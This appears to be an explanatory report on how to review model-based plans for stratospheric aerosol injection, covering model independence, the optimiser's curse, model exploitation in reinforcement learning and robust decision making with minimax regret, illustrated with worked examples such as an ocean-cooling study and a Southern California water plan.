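*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that good models should agree wherever observations firmly establish how a process works. Independence matters where the evidence is weak. A reviewer should therefore look for models that differ in the weakly supported processes the recommendation depends on, rather than models that differ as much as possible overall.

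Under Annan and Hargreaves' definition, two models are not independent if learning that one overestimated the cooling would make the reviewer think the same error more likely in the other. A reviewer who knows nothing about how the models were built has no reason to link their errors and will count them as independent. The reviewer therefore needs to know what code, equations, training data and tuning targets the models share. A 2018 study cited by Abramowitz and colleagues found that sharing even one component made two models' results measurably closer.

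For the four models in G6-1.5K-SAI and for AI emulators, that history suggests some useful additions.

| Part of the calculation | What the existing models share | A model that could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Particle growth | Modal schemes | One with a sectional scheme, or a simpler bulk scheme that tracks only total mass |
| Birth of new particles | In most, a formula developed for the lower atmosphere | One with a formula fitted to laboratory experiments |
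| Movement of particles | In at least two, circulation that is too fast | A transport calculation driven by reconstructed winds |
| Learned weather and climate | Training on ERA5 | An emulator trained on several physics-based models, or directly on observations |

Lee and colleagues recommend running the experiment with bulk and sectional schemes. Visioni (2026), in *A framework for understanding and narrowing modeling uncertainties for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, provides some evidence that aerosols are a good place to start. It estimates that resolving differences in how models represent them could reduce overall uncertainty by 33 per cent for surface temperature and 39 per cent for rainfall. The estimate is based on differences between existing models, so it cannot include an error they all share.

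An emulator trained on CESM learns CESM's errors, so its agreement with CESM is not independent evidence. Swapping one process scheme inside a model such as legoESM tests that process, but the two versions still share every other part.

A different model also has to be good enough to be useful. The AI ensemble disagreed more about moisture when the ocean was warmer, and much of that increase came from ACE2.1-ERA5, whose land surface wrongly cooled. Any added model should first pass the tests of conservation and known responses. Ranking candidates by accuracy alone is not enough, because the most accurate may be near-copies of one another. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study in which models chosen by performance alone sometimes gave a worse average than models picked at random.

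A recommended way to test any method of choosing or weighting climate models is to treat one model as reality. The researcher withholds that model's projections of the future, applies the method using only its simulation of the past, and checks whether the chosen or weighted models predict the withheld projections better than the full set does. The researcher then repeats the test with each of the other models as reality. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on the real climate, but one that passes may still fail, because models resemble one another more than they resemble the Earth.

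The reviewer should request intermediate as well as final results from every model, and decide in advance what will count as disagreement. For SAI, disagreement could be a cooling per tonne below 0.08°C or above 0.14°C, or a cooling between those values that comes from an AOD per tonne outside the range of the first four models.

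## Checking an intervention that an optimiser chose

Suppose several reasonably independent models agree that an injection plan would cool the planet by 1°C. How much to trust that prediction still depends on how the developers chose the plan. If a committee proposed it for reasons unrelated to the models' predictions, the models' errors are as likely to make it look too bad as too good. But if an optimiser picked it from thousands of candidates because it scored best, the errors probably make it look too good, because searching by score favours plans whose benefits the models overstate as well as plans that work.

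### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the simplest case, several plans have the same true value, and a model estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased. The decision-maker picks the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan with the largest error.

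If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all n errors are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. For 100 plans, this equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.5 to the power 1/100, or 0.993, so the median of the largest error is about 2.46. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.51, because the largest error is occasionally very large.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
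|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If 100 plans would each cool the planet by 1.0°C and the typical error is 0.1°C, the plan the optimiser chooses will appear to cool it by about 1.25°C.

The bias also arises when the plans differ in true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan. If the estimates are right on average, the truly best plan's estimate averages its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

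Differences between the plans' true values reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper gives figures for three plans with equally spaced true values. When the gaps are one standard deviation, the decision-maker picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time but still overestimates the chosen plan's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.

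Shared errors also reduce the bias. Plans tested in the same climate model share many errors, and only the errors they don't share can affect which plan the search selects. If the errors of each pair of plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimates in the table halve. The shared error remains and could make all the plans look too good or too bad.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the choice may be sound even though its estimate is too high. An official also needs the estimate to decide whether to intervene at all. Comparing the chosen plan with not intervening favours the plan, because selection inflates only the plan's estimate.

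### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what the decision-maker would have expected before seeing it. In the simplest version:

revised estimate = prior average + w × (model's estimate − prior average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across plans, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors. Suppose a reviewer expects plans of a certain kind to remove 60 per cent of the warming on average, with a τ of 10 percentage points. The model estimates 90 per cent for the winning plan. If σ is also 10 points, w is 0.5 and the revised estimate is 75 per cent. Shrinkage can also change the ranking. If a rival plan has an estimate of 85 per cent and a σ of 5 points, its revised estimate is 80 per cent, which puts it ahead.

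The correction depends on having the right σ and the right prior. If σ is really 20 points, the revised estimate for the original winner should be 66 per cent, not 75. A developer who sets σ from repeated runs of one model leaves out structural error and will shrink the estimate far too little. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends the correction, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. For a new kind of intervention, there is no record of similar plans to base one on.

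### Accurate models and spurious benefits

Showing that a model predicts well isn't enough to justify a plan optimised with it, though people often use this defence. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show why in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In their example, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose and then falls steeply to zero just before the maximum dose. A modeller fits a straight line to unlimited data.

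Suppose the benefit rises with dose, peaks at 1 when the dose is 0.99 of the maximum, and falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to this curve is accurate at almost every dose, with a typical error of only about 0.06 across the range. Because the line always rises, an optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and its error is largest. Refitting the line to new data gives the same answer because the error is structural.

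Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real use of such models, assigning refugees to American cities to increase employment. Published studies had estimated gains of 22 to 75 per cent. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the city, but not on how well the two matched. Every city was full, so no reassignment could raise total employment. The researchers trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used it to place 1,000 more in 43 cities, and used the same model to estimate the gain, which came out at around 60 per cent. Evaluating the placements with models refitted to resampled data did not reliably remove the bias, and for one type of model the bias was at least as large as before.

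This shows that the method can produce estimates as large as the published gains when there is no gain, though it doesn't prove that the published gains are false. The method is common. Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimised decisions from data, and found that 53 used a model to estimate the benefit. Of those 53, 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision.

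If past refugee assignments were random, researchers have a better check. They can look at the outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the new method would have sent them. There is no record of randomly assigned climate interventions, so a reviewer of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has to rely on other models.

### An ocean-cooling plan designed by gradients

The ocean-cooling study by Dubey and colleagues is an unusually complete example for a reviewer to examine. They used JAX-GCM, a physics-based atmosphere model built so that gradients can be calculated through it. A gradient indicates how a small change in each setting would change the score, so the optimiser can improve all the settings at once instead of trying them one by one.

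The optimiser chose the amount of cooling in five bands of ocean, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° north and south. Weather is chaotic, so gradients become unreliable over long simulations. Over one or two weeks, the gradients pointed within about 10 degrees of the direction found by changing each amount and rerunning the model. Over four weeks, they were typically more than 40 degrees off. The researchers therefore optimised eight days at a time. In each segment, the optimiser adjusted the five amounts 15 times, then the model ran for eight days with the final amounts. The next segment started where that run ended. A two-year run had 91 segments.

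In each segment, the optimiser minimised a loss, a score for which lower is better:

L = αm² + βs² + μ × average(a²) + λ × average((a − a′)²)

- m is the average temperature error over land, meaning the difference from the same model without the warming.
- s² is the variance of that error from place to place.
- a is the cooling in a band, and a′ is its value in the previous segment. The last two terms discourage strong cooling and abrupt changes.

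The researchers set α to 1, μ to 0.01 and λ to 0.1, and compared two values of β. With β at 0, the temperature part of the loss depends only on the average land temperature, so it is zero if half the land is 2°C too warm and the other half 2°C too cold. With β at 0.5, the same errors add 2 to the loss, so the optimiser also has to correct the temperature pattern.

With the pattern included, the plan removed 92.3 ± 0.4 per cent of the average land warming. The ± 0.4 is the spread across ten runs in which the optimiser started from different settings. Varying the starting weather gave a similar spread. Neither spread includes structural error, and using 0.4 as σ in the shrinkage formula would hardly change the estimate.

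### Outcomes outside the objective

Judged only by the share of warming removed, the plan that targeted just the average land temperature did slightly better, at 93.2 per cent against 92.3 per cent for the plan that targeted the pattern. But it concentrated its cooling on the equator, beneath the tropical rain belt. Warming had brought too much rain there, and the plan replaced the excess with a shortage of similar size. The plan that targeted the pattern cooled the equator less, and its rainfall error there was almost ten times smaller, although neither objective included rainfall.

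The number of bands made a similar difference. With three bands instead of five, the optimiser still removed about three-quarters of the land warming, but rainfall over land was no closer to normal than with no intervention.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that designers should judge a plan by outcomes it was not optimised for. But their good result for rainfall may not carry over to SAI. They cite earlier simulations of aerosol injection in which controlling the global average temperature and two broad north–south measures did not restore rainfall until the researchers made rainfall an explicit target. The ocean experiment is also easier because the warming and the remedy are both changes in sea temperature, so cooling every part of the ocean by 4°C would cancel the warming exactly. SAI would offset the effect of greenhouse gases by reducing sunlight, which does not affect rainfall in the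 same way as the gases do.

### The plan against simpler plans

To test how much of the benefit came from optimisation, the researchers also applied the same cooling to all five bands, with the same total effort as the optimised plan. This left about 22 per cent of the typical error in the land temperature pattern, compared with 19 per cent for the optimised plan. For rainfall, the figures were about 38 and 32 per cent. Uniform ocean cooling therefore achieved most of the optimised plan's improvement.

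They then held each band at its average value from the optimised plan. These five constants did as well as the plan's 455 values, within the spread between runs, so the eight-day adjustments had added no measurable benefit. On average land temperature alone, cooling each band by 4°C did better than the optimised plan in a one-year comparison, ending within 0.05°C of the target, while the plan ended 0.25°C above it.

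### The transfer test

Dubey and colleagues replayed the finished plan unchanged in LUCIE, an emulator trained on the ERA5 weather reconstruction, and in NeuralGCM, the hybrid model. The table shows their scores converted into reductions in the typical error across land, compared with each model's own warmed run.

| | JAX-GCM | NeuralGCM | LUCIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, optimised plan | 80% | 79% | 34% |
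| Temperature, 4°C in every band | 76% | 69% | −12% |
| Rainfall, optimised plan | 63% | 29% | 25% |
| Rainfall, 4°C in every band | 56% | 5% | 0% |

The optimised plan beat uniform cooling in every model, which is evidence that it does more than exploit a quirk of JAX-GCM. But its benefit for rainfall was less than half as large in both of the other models, and that drop matters more to an official than the ranking does.

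The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because JAX-GCM's equations for the large-scale flow of air come from NeuralGCM and the two could easily share errors. When the researchers used each model to optimise a separate plan, NeuralGCM's plan also cooled most at 45° north, but LUCIE's cooled most at 20° north and south, by more than 4°C, and least at 45° north. The plans removed 92 per cent of the average land warming in NeuralGCM and 82 per cent in LUCIE, so reporting only those percentages would have hidden the disagreement over where to cool.

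LUCIE can't reliably settle that disagreement. With the ocean 4°C warmer, its land warmed by only 1.8°C, compared with 3.8°C in JAX-GCM and 3.9°C in NeuralGCM. Other emulators showed similar faults in uniform-warming tests. The comparison was limited to one year because NeuralGCM became unstable after about that long. The warmed runs were outside the training range of both LUCIE and NeuralGCM, and every percentage in their columns depends on those runs. The transfer test therefore supports the plan's general shape more than its size, and only for the question the simulations were set up to answer.

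The researchers describe the plan as feasible but not provably optimal, and they do not present it as ready for use. They add that it may depend on the model that supplied the gradients.

### Planners that exploit learned models

Researchers have met the same problem many times in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Some of these programs learn a model of their surroundings from data and then use it to plan. The planner often finds actions that earn a high reward in the model but a low one in reality, which is known as model exploitation.

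*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, any model whose ranking differs from the true one will reverse at least one pair, unless either ranking treats all policies as equal. This holds even among policies close to the best, and even when the model predicts well.

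A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also proves an upper limit on its size. Let δ be the largest difference, at any step, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the true ones. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the planner looks about H steps ahead, a simple version of the limit is δH². With a δ of 0.001 and ten steps, the limit is 0.1, or 1 per cent of the greatest possible reward. The model then cannot reverse two policies if the gap between them exceeds 0.1 in both the model and reality. With 100 steps, the limit is 10, or 10 per cent, so the same small error matters much more in a long plan. A reviewer can't calculate the limit for SAI, because δ depends on the true probabilities. The proof also covers only systems with finitely many states and actions.

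Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that predicted and actual rewards stayed close when the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step from the pendulum's actual state. The optimiser in the ocean study also planned in short segments, of eight days each, but it replanned from JAX-GCM's own simulated state, so nothing corrected the model's errors.

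### Penalties for uncertainty

A common remedy is to lower the score of plans that enter conditions the model knows little about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with:

penalised reward = r − k × u

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for a given state and action, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and k is large enough, a policy's penalised score is provably never higher than its true value. The planner can still leave familiar conditions, but only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

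Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots, using fixed sets of past data. In 11 of 12 standard tests, the planner with the penalty had a higher average score than a similar planner without it. In the twelfth, the penalty cut the score from 56 to 24. The difference was largest when a four-legged robot had to run at an angle after the model had learned only from data on running straight ahead. The planner with the penalty scored 2,531 and the one without it scored 14.

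The proof does not cover the version they tested. Because the true error is unknown, they set u to the largest uncertainty estimate from several learned models, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), poor uncertainty estimates often make penalised planners perform worse. Variants such as MOReL, which *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes as discouraging policies from entering uncertain regions, also depend on recognising where the model is unreliable.

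Penalties can also be too cautious, as *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues of existing methods. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty. Its planner maximises the average reward across an ensemble of learned models and cuts a simulation short when the models' predictions differ too much. On 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the past data contained few good actions.

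Part of that success comes from learning by trial. In one example, the data cover only one of two options. A heavily penalised planner always chooses that option, while the new planner briefly tries the other and keeps it if it is better. SAI doesn't allow such a brief trial, which is a reason to accept some excess caution.

A reviewer can penalise climate plans on which models disagree by subtracting k times the spread between models from the average predicted benefit. Suppose the models predict that one plan removes 92 per cent of the warming on average, with a spread of 20 percentage points, and that another removes 85 per cent, with a spread of 5. If k is 1, the plans score 72 and 80, so the second ranks higher. The penalty does not account for errors that the models share.

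### A procedure for checking the plan

The reviewer should first ask the developers to freeze the plan and to state how many candidates the search evaluated. The remaining checks are then:

1. List the outcomes that the objective left out and examine them before the headline score. For SAI these include rainfall by region and season, the start of the monsoon, temperature extremes and the ozone layer. The reviewer should set acceptable limits in advance, because someone who sees the results first can usually find a reason to accept them.
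2. Run the frozen plan in models that played no part in designing it. A refitted copy of the original model does not count. The withheld models must first pass the tests of known responses, or their verdict will mean as little as LUCIE's. If the developers change the plan after seeing these results, the reviewer needs another withheld model.
3. Let at least one withheld model optimise a plan of its own. If it chooses a very different plan, the location or timing of the intervention depends on the model, even if both plans score well.
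4. Compare the plan with simpler ones that use the same total effort, such as equal injections at every site or a constant rate. If a simpler plan does nearly as well in the withheld models, the official should prefer it, because its details give the search fewer ways to exploit the model's errors.
5. Test nearby plans. The reviewer can change each injection rate by 10 per cent, move a site by a few degrees or delay the start by a year. A benefit that disappears after such a small change probably comes from a quirk of the model. In the ocean study, changing the settings by about 10 per cent barely altered the loss, which is reassuring about the plan within JAX-GCM. These runs also need a withheld model, because the straight line in the dose example is perfectly smooth where the true benefit collapses.

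The official's briefing should give the benefit found in the withheld models, not the score from the model used to choose the plan. For the ocean study, it would state that the plan reduced the typical error in land temperature by 34 to 79 per cent and in rainfall by 25 to 29 per cent, and that one of the two models used to calculate those ranges responds poorly to a warmer ocean.

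## Comparing options with robust decision making

Once an injection plan has passed these checks, the official must compare it with the alternatives, including refusal. This is easy if every credible model ranks the options in the same order, but usually the models disagree and nobody can assign them probabilities that everyone accepts. In that situation, analysts can use robust decision making. They test the options across many plausible models and futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. The method comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes it.

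### Regret across three model structures

Suppose an official has three structurally different models of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). In model A, the particles cool the planet as planned. In B, heavy injection makes the particles grow and fall out early, so a full programme achieves no more than a small one. In C, sustained injection disrupts the monsoon through a process that A and B leave out. The official can approve full deployment, approve a staged start that stops if harm appears, or do nothing. The figures are invented and give each option's net benefit compared with doing nothing.

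| Net benefit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Staged start | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given case than the best option for that case. If A is right, full deployment is best, so the staged start has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4 and doing nothing has a regret of 10. If B is right, full deployment and the staged start both achieve the best result, which is 4. If C is right, doing nothing is best, so full deployment has a regret of 0 − (−20) = 20 and the staged start has a regret of 3.

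| Regret | A | B | C | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged start | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The staged start has the smallest maximum regret, so an official who follows the minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, would choose it.

Two other rules also work without probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is doing nothing, because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −3 and −20 for the other options. An official following this rule would refuse any intervention that does any harm in even one model, however large its benefits in the others. Minimax regret avoids this because it counts the benefits lost by refusing.

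Under a satisficing rule, any option that meets a set standard is acceptable. If the standard is a loss of no more than 5 in any structure and a gain of at least 4 in two of them, only the staged start passes.

### How likely structure C would have to be

An official who is willing to use probabilities would compare expected values, the average results weighted by probability. Suppose the official thinks A is twice as likely as B but has no idea how likely C is. If p is the probability of C, then A has a probability of 2(1 − p)/3 and B has (1 − p)/3. The expected values are:

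full deployment: 10 × 2(1 − p)/3 + 4 × (1 − p)/3 − 20p = 8 − 28p

staged start: 6 × 2(1 − p)/3 + 4 × (1 − p)/3 − 3p = 5.33 − 8.33p

Full deployment is better than the staged start only if 2.67 is greater than 19.67p, which means the probability of C is below about 14 per cent. Between 14 and 64 per cent, the staged start is better than both full deployment and doing nothing. Two advisers who put C at 20 and 60 per cent should therefore both recommend the staged start, even though they disagree a great deal about the science. The official only has to judge whether the probability is below 14 per cent, above 64 per cent or in between.

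### How an extra option can reverse the ranking

An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose a developer adds a fourth option, injecting a different material. It does harm under A and B, scoring −6 in each, but scores 8 under C because it avoids the process that causes the trouble there. The best result under C is now 8 instead of 0, so the regret of every other option under C rises by 8.

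| Regret with a fourth option | A | B | C | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Staged start | 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Different material | 16 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

With the new material included, doing nothing has the smallest maximum regret, so the decision changes from a staged start to refusal. This happens even though the official would not choose the new material and the results of the other options are unchanged. If the developer withdraws the material, the staged start again has the smallest maximum regret.

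Someone who wants a particular result could exploit this by adding or removing options. The official should therefore settle the list before seeing any results and exclude options that nobody could carry out. Expected values and fixed standards are a useful cross-check, because adding an option doesn't change how the others score on them.

### Framing the decision and running the cases

Real decisions involve far more than nine numbers. Lempert and colleagues begin by sorting what the parties know and what they dispute into four categories. The last column gives examples for SAI.

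| Heading | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy levers | The actions open to decision-makers | Amount, place and timing of injection; refusal |
| Outside uncertainties | Factors that decision-makers don't control | Future emissions, large eruptions |
| Relationships | How actions and outside factors produce results | Particle growth, cloud response, ocean circulation |
| Measures | The standards for judging results | Temperature, monsoon rain, ozone, cost |

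Structural error belongs under relationships. Lempert and colleagues note that a computer can vary a model's parameters more easily than its structure, so analysts who automate everything may neglect the relationships row. Measures stay separate because the parties may value them differently.

The analysts then run every option through every combination of structure and parameters, or a sample of them. Sampling is usually necessary, since ten factors with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Testing only central values would miss too much. Elder and colleagues calculate that with 15 independent, normally distributed uncertainties, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its average.

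Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures at this stage and reject them later if they prove implausible. Wrongly leaving out a future does more damage than wrongly including one, because nobody will find the failure it would have exposed.

Large climate models are too slow for thousands of runs, so analysts may use emulators. In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) trained emulators on a model of the world's electricity systems and used them to test policies for India across thousands of possible futures. Policy packages that included a partial phase-out of some technologies were more robust than others, though slow construction and grid connection hindered them.

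All those futures shared one model structure, however. Burton and colleagues caution that the original model has investors compare technologies by lifetime cost, while some other models have them compare expected profits, which would probably make renewables less attractive to cautious investors. An official who hears that a plan succeeded in thousands of futures should ask how many model structures produced them.

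### Finding the conditions in which an option fails

The analysts next look for what the failures of an option have in common, a step known as scenario discovery. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues started a simple search at hundreds of random points and let it move towards futures with higher regret. Analysts now mostly use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that looks for a simple description of the failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, explain how it works:

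1. The analyst marks each run as a failure or a success.
2. PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every run. The box is a set of limits, one range for each uncertain factor.
3. It considers cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each numerical range, or removing one category, such as one particle scheme.
4. In the simplest version, it makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process. The method is "patient" because each cut is small.
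5. The analyst chooses one box from the resulting series.

That choice is based on three qualities. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs in the box that are failures. The third is how easily people can understand the box, which usually depends on how many factors it limits.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs of a staged start fail. PRIM first removes the 100 runs with the smallest particles, only one of which failed, so the share of failures rises from 10 to 11 per cent. After more cuts, the box contains 120 runs, 80 of which fail. In all 120, particles grow beyond 0.5 micrometres and the monsoon responds strongly to cooling. The coverage is 80 per cent and the density 67 per cent. The official learns that the plan is at risk when both conditions hold, and can ask what evidence exists about each.

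Boxes with higher density usually have lower coverage. In a worked example from the EMA Workbench software guide *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box that PRIM finds contains only runs of interest, but it captures just 45 of the 89 and limits six factors, which an official would struggle to remember.

The simplest version of PRIM can also mishandle rival model structures. Analysts enter these as categories, and removing a category discards many runs at once, while trimming a numerical range discards few. In Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's example of 110 runs, the simple version removes a whole category that includes five of the 30 runs of interest. A version that divides the improvement by the number of runs removed makes a better cut, so it is the better choice for comparing model structures.

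PRIM may also find patterns that arose by chance. The 2018 conference presentation *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* describes how to guard against this by testing each limit for statistical significance and discarding any box with a limit that fails. Even a reliable box doesn't give the probability of failure. The 12 per cent of runs in the invented example depends on the ranges the analysts chose to sample.

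### Revising the options and showing the trade-offs

Knowing how an option fails helps people design a better one. Lempert and colleagues showed this with a simple simulation of economic growth, population and pollution in a rich North and a poor South over the twenty-first century. They judged the results by four measures, because some people care mainly about their own region or about income, and others about the whole world or the environment.

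The researchers started with 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. Every one failed badly by at least one measure in a wide range of futures. A slight effort was too weak when the economy grew much faster than technology became cleaner, and a crash effort wasted money when technology was improving quickly anyway. They then tried strategies that set a target for pollution instead of a fixed effort. The most promising of these did badly when reducing pollution in the South was very expensive, so they added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target if the annual cost exceeded 1 per cent of output.

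The new strategy had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures tested. In the worst of these, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics.

The researchers calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be to justify the best alternative, rather than guessing how likely they were. Each would need to be nearly ten times as likely as any future outside the group. Together, the 51 would then have a probability of almost 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely. People who can't agree on a probability can instead discuss whether it is at least that high, as with the 14 per cent in the three-structure example.

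Finally, colleagues playing interested parties tried to think of surprises that would defeat the strategy. They suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic and a generation that cared about nothing its ancestors valued. The researchers built each into the simulation, mostly by changing its structure, and the strategy's regret changed only a little. The exercise demonstrated the method but was too simple to guide actual policy.

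### A water plan for Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan by simulating it in 200 cases, with different assumptions about climate, the cost of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. In 120 of those cases, the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the agency's original estimate, which the agency defined as failure.

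Three of the six uncertain factors together explained most of the plan's failures, which occurred when rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened together.

The analysts then compared revised plans. In one, the agency would take the same first steps but review the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. This cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency adopted this version and added early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but was the hardest option to carry out.

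These numbers come from the people who developed the method, and they are counts of simulated failures, not real ones. The agency kept its original plan as a starting point but added regular reviews and brought some investment forward. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also won support from customers who doubted climate change, presumably because nobody had to accept a particular climate forecast.

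The US Bureau of Reclamation has since used a similar approach for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The agency judges each set of operating rules by how well it meets goals across a wide range of river flows and by the flows in which it is likely to fail (Bureau of Reclamation, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026). The draft analysis covered 1,200 possible futures, according to McNeece's *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (2026).

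The seven states that share the river still did not reach a deal. In August 2026, the federal government issued its own plan, which sets operating guidelines for two years within a ten-year framework (Winslow, 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). Analysts can show which rules fail in a drier climate, but the states also disagree about how to share the water, and a simulation can't settle that. Governments considering SAI would face the same problem if a plan did well on average but reduced rainfall in one country.

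### Emissions cuts across 100 model structures

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) applies minimax regret to 100 model structures at once. Each structure combines published components into a model of the economy and climate, using one of five scenarios of population and economic growth, one of two simple climate models, one of two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and one of five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

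For each structure, they used an optimiser to find the best path for cutting carbon dioxide emissions, averaging over uncertain parameters. They then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 structures and calculated its regret in each. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80 per cent of the paths reach zero later, and 30 per cent only after 2100. With the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures. Across all the paths, peak warming reaches up to 5°C.

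The chosen path is strict because cutting emissions too little usually leads to more regret than cutting them too much. When total emissions are 500 billion tonnes of carbon above the best level for a structure, average regret is about four times as high as when they are 500 billion tonnes below it, and maximum regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come mostly from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

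The researchers also optimised a path for the average of all 100 structures, weighted equally. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax path. They conclude that focusing on regret favours faster cuts. They support this with a second rule, which chooses the candidate with the lowest *average* regret. That candidate also reaches zero in 2050.

That second result is puzzling. With equal weights, a path's average regret is the average of the best possible results minus the average of its own results. The first average is the same for every path, so the path with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average result. In the three-structure example, the staged start ranks first on both, with average benefit and average regret both equal to 2.3. By the paper's definitions, the equal-weight path should have had the lowest average regret if the researchers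 had included it among the candidates. The thirty-year difference must have another cause, such as the restriction to 100 candidates or the numerical optimisation. The comparison between minimax regret and averaging is still valid, but the second rule is weak evidence that regret in general favours faster cuts.

Rennels and colleagues avoid one problem with regret by measuring each path against the best one an optimiser can find for that structure, so adding another path to the list would not change the existing regrets. Their results still depend on which structures they include. Both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same older model and differ only in when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible. If rapid cuts could cost much more than either version allows, the study would underestimate the regret of cutting too fast. They acknowledge that they had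 few cost models to choose from. They also leave out climate tipping points, which might favour faster cuts.

### Dependence on the listed structures

Critics can fairly object that analysts determine much of the result when they choose which structures to include. If the official in the three-structure example had not known about C, full deployment would have had no regret. Elder and colleagues warn that running several hundred scenarios can make uncertainty look fully explored when it isn't.

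Averaging has the same weakness, and near-copies of a model can also skew the result. Suppose the official gives every model equal weight and the list contains five near-copies of A, one B and one C. Full deployment then averages 4.9 and the staged start 4.4, so the copies change the decision. They have no effect on maximum regret. This matters for climate models, many of which share code and data.

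However, a single extreme structure can decide a minimax ranking. If the staged start lost 11 in C instead of 3, its maximum regret would be 11 and doing nothing would rank first. An opponent of SAI could block any plan by adding a model in which the plan does badly enough. The reviewer should therefore require every structure to pass the same tests of conservation and known responses, and should report which structure determines each option's maximum regret. The comparison also needs a separate allowance for structures that nobody has thought of.

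### Thresholds and value judgements

Choosing a threshold involves a value judgment, even though it can look technical. If the official rules out any option that loses more than 3 in some structure, the staged start passes, but if the limit is 2, only doing nothing passes. Likewise, a limit stricter than the water agency's 20 per cent would have turned some of its successes into failures.

Analysts can't remove such judgements, but they can make them visible. The people responsible for the decision should set the thresholds, preferably before they see the results. The analysts should repeat the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds, and report any change in the preferred option in the briefing.

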